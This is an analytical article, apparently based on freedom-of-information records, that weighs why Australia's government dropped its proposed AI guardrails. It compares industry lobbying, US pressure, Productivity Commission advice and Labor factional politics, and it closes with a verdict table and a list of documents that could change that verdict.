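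### What if the lobbying made no difference?

If the government had dropped the guardrails purely for its own reasons, the files would probably look much as they do now. Ministers would still have met the Tech Council, because it represents an industry they wanted to expand. Officials would still have written briefs predicting what companies would ask for, and advisers would still have sent out advance copies. These documents are almost useless for deciding between the two explanations.

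The June brief is more useful, although its evidence on industry influence is mixed. Officials in the industry department called the Tech Council's main argument a delaying tactic, which they wouldn't have done if the council had captured the department. But if the department's advice had decided the matter, the government would probably have kept working on the guardrails. The brief doesn't show whether lobbying, the Productivity Commission or something else persuaded ministers to go against that advice.

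Companies can also influence a government without asking for anything. If ministers believe that strict rules will drive away investment, they may drop the rules before anyone complains. The prediction about Kwon shows that officials were thinking about this possibility. In June 2025, Amazon had also announced plans to invest A$20 billion in Australian data centres. FOI requests are bad at detecting this kind of influence because it doesn't require a meeting, a letter or a threat.

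### The rival explanations

#### Pressure from the Trump administration

Husic has said the government "blinked" in the face of Trump, according to ABC News (2026). He was the minister responsible when the pause began, so he was in a good position to know. He also lost his job and his main policy, which gives him a reason to blame timidity rather than any weakness in the proposal.

Trump revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI safety in January 2025, and within months Riley linked the Australian pause to the new administration. The timing is consistent with that link. Electronic Frontiers Australia's *EFA calls for urgent legislative action on AI safety* gives a similar explanation, but it relies on the InnovationAus reporting, so it isn't independent confirmation.

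Later events offer weaker support. In his speech launching the plan, Ayres described Australia's industrial policy as central to its relationship with the US and mentioned the critical minerals agreement the two countries had signed in October. This shows that the government cared about the relationship, but it had also done so under previous US presidents. Australia also went ahead with its ban on social media accounts for under-16s despite opposition from large American companies, so fear of the US government evidently didn't decide every technology policy.

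US government pressure is also hard to separate from industry lobbying. OpenAI offered its partnerships with foreign countries "in coordination with the US government". A company could ask American officials to raise its concerns with Australia, and that request would be in US government records rather than Australian ones.

#### The Productivity Commission's economic case

The commission's advice came just before Chalmers's announcement, and Startup Daily reported that tensions within the Labor Party grew after the advice. Chalmers had commissioned the inquiry in December 2024, so it wasn't a response to the Tech Council's June meeting with ministers. The commission is therefore the best-supported explanation for the August step.

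The economic argument is weaker than the commission's influence suggests. The commission estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over ten years, but that is an estimate of AI's benefits, not of the cost of the guardrails. The Treasury also warned Chalmers in September that some estimates of AI's effect on productivity were up to 30 times higher than others. A government can still find a weak argument persuasive, especially if it comes from an official adviser and supports something ministers already want to do.

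A decision on copyright shows the limits of both the commission's advice and industry lobbying. AI companies wanted an exception that would let them train models on copyrighted material, and the commission had raised the idea in the same interim report. Industry and the commission were pushing in broadly the same direction, as they had on the guardrails, but this time the government decided against them. Rowland announced on 26 October 2025 that it wouldn't consider an exception.

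One likely reason is that musicians, writers and media companies fought hard against the copyright exception, while the guardrails had no equally powerful defenders. But the two cases also differ in other ways. The commission only asked for views on the exception, whereas it firmly recommended pausing the guardrails. Refusing to change a law is also easier than passing a new one.

#### Ayres's view that existing law is enough

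Ayres told senators in December 2025 that existing laws applied to harm from AI and that regulators were responsible for enforcing them, according to Startup Daily. At the same hearings, Senator David Pocock accused the government of "basically giving us industry lines". Ayres's argument is similar to the industry's, but he could have reached it independently.

The bigger problem is that Ayres's explanation conflicts with what his own officials told him in June. According to Fraser, a legal scholar, the consultation on the guardrails also found existing laws inadequate, and the government dropped the proposal "with almost no explanation". Ayres was free to disagree with his officials and the consultation, but without a document showing what changed his mind, we can't tell whether the explanation he gave was his reason or a justification he adopted afterwards.

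The government's actions in July 2026 weaken the explanation a little further. The government proposed a new framework for automated decisions, so it evidently found at least one gap in existing law. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, when an interviewer asked whether Husic had been right about guardrails, Ayres began his answer by describing standards for data centres.

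#### Factional politics

Husic lost his ministry in a deal between Labor's factions, according to ABC News. Such deals divide ministerial posts among groups of MPs, and there is no sign in the records that AI policy or technology companies played a part in this one. The deal could still have led to the guardrails' withdrawal by removing the minister who cared most about them. Fraser writes that the process "evaporated" when Ayres took over.

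The change of minister can't be the whole explanation, because the pause began while Husic was still in office. After he left, Startup Daily reported in August that Labor MPs were divided over AI legislation, which suggests the proposal still had supporters. The change probably made the withdrawal easier, but not inevitable. FOI requests won't reveal much about the debate within Labor, since FOI law doesn't cover party meetings.

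### What unions and AI safety groups got

Groups other than companies lobbied too. One passage in the drafts promises unions and workers "a strong voice" in how employers adopt AI. Between the 16 and 27 November versions, "consultation and co-design with workers" became "*meaningful* consultation and co-design". On 6 November, a ministerial adviser had also asked for a longer section on how AI affects workers, mentioning surveillance and more intense work.

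This is a clearer change in wording than anything the records show for OpenAI or Anthropic, but it doesn't prove union influence. The released pages don't include a request from a union, and Ayres is a former union official who may have wanted the change himself. The office of the workplace relations minister was also reviewing the draft. Unions were talking to industry directly, too, and in August Sally McManus, who leads the Australian Council of Trade Unions, called discussions with the Tech Council a "breakthrough".

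AI safety experts also lobbied before the final decision. Soon after Ayres and Charlton took office, the campaign group Australians for AI Safety organised a letter asking them to create an AI safety institute and pass an AI Act, according to Kalkine Media's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts*. The government agreed to the institute but not the act. Husic had already promised an institute in 2024, so the letter may have had little influence on that decision.

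By 2026, safety groups had direct access to Charlton's office. One of them, Good Ancestors, was scheduled to meet his adviser on 19 May and sent a proposal beforehand for licensing AI training in Australia, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Earlier that month, over 125 people signed a letter urging the government to screen imports of synthetic DNA. The signatories included an Anthropic employee, so lobbyists can't be divided neatly into "industry" and "safety".

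These contacts came after the withdrawal, so they aren't evidence that safety groups had a fair hearing before it. Barrett argues that industry had access while the people the guardrails would have protected had no equivalent forum. That may be right, but proving it would require a list of all of Ayres's and Charlton's meetings in 2025, including those with consumer and human rights groups.

### The verdict

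| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Industry had frequent access before the final decision | Shown |
| The Tech Council asked for a review of gaps before any reform, and the government later adopted that approach | Shown |
| Officials warned Ayres that this was a delaying tactic | Shown |
| The change in US policy contributed to the early pause | Likely |
| The Productivity Commission contributed to the August decision | Likely |
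| Industry opposition contributed to the withdrawal | Likely, but its importance is unclear |
| The guardrails would have survived without industry lobbying | Unsupported |
| The 5 June meeting decided the outcome | Unsupported |
| OpenAI or Anthropic persuaded the government to drop the guardrails | Unsupported |
| The advance copies show that companies shaped the plan | Wrong, because the plan was finished |

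Industry opposition was probably one of several causes, because the Tech Council had access at the right times, made a recognisable request and got what it wanted, while the officials who opposed its argument lost. But the American shift and the commission's advice might have been enough on their own, so neither the stronger claim that lobbying changed the outcome nor any claim of regulatory capture has been proven.

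### Documents that would change the verdict

Several documents could move the verdict in either direction, and researchers can request some of them by name.

- **The "Regulatory Mapping documents".** An email of 9 November 2025 mentions these in its subject line, but they aren't in the release. If they found few gaps in existing law, Ayres's explanation would become much stronger. If they found many, it would be harder to believe.
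- **The regulation section in each draft of the plan.** The November emails give the file names. If an early draft included guardrails and a later one didn't, researchers could compare the date of the change with the dates of meetings.
- **Notes of the 3 and 5 June meetings.** These could show whether OpenAI made the argument that officials predicted, and how ministers responded to the Tech Council.
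- **Advice to Husic about the pause.** A brief from early 2025 that discussed American retaliation but not industry objections would support Husic's account.
- **Messages between Australia's embassy in Washington and Canberra.** These could show whether American officials complained about the guardrails, and whether they named any companies. The foreign relations exemption would probably cover the most useful parts.
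- **The redacted passage in Chalmers's September brief.** It could reveal what the Treasury thought OpenAI or other investors wanted from AI regulation.
- **The cabinet papers.** These are the most likely place to find the government's actual reasons. Australia normally opens cabinet records after 20 years, so those from 2025 should become public in January 2046.
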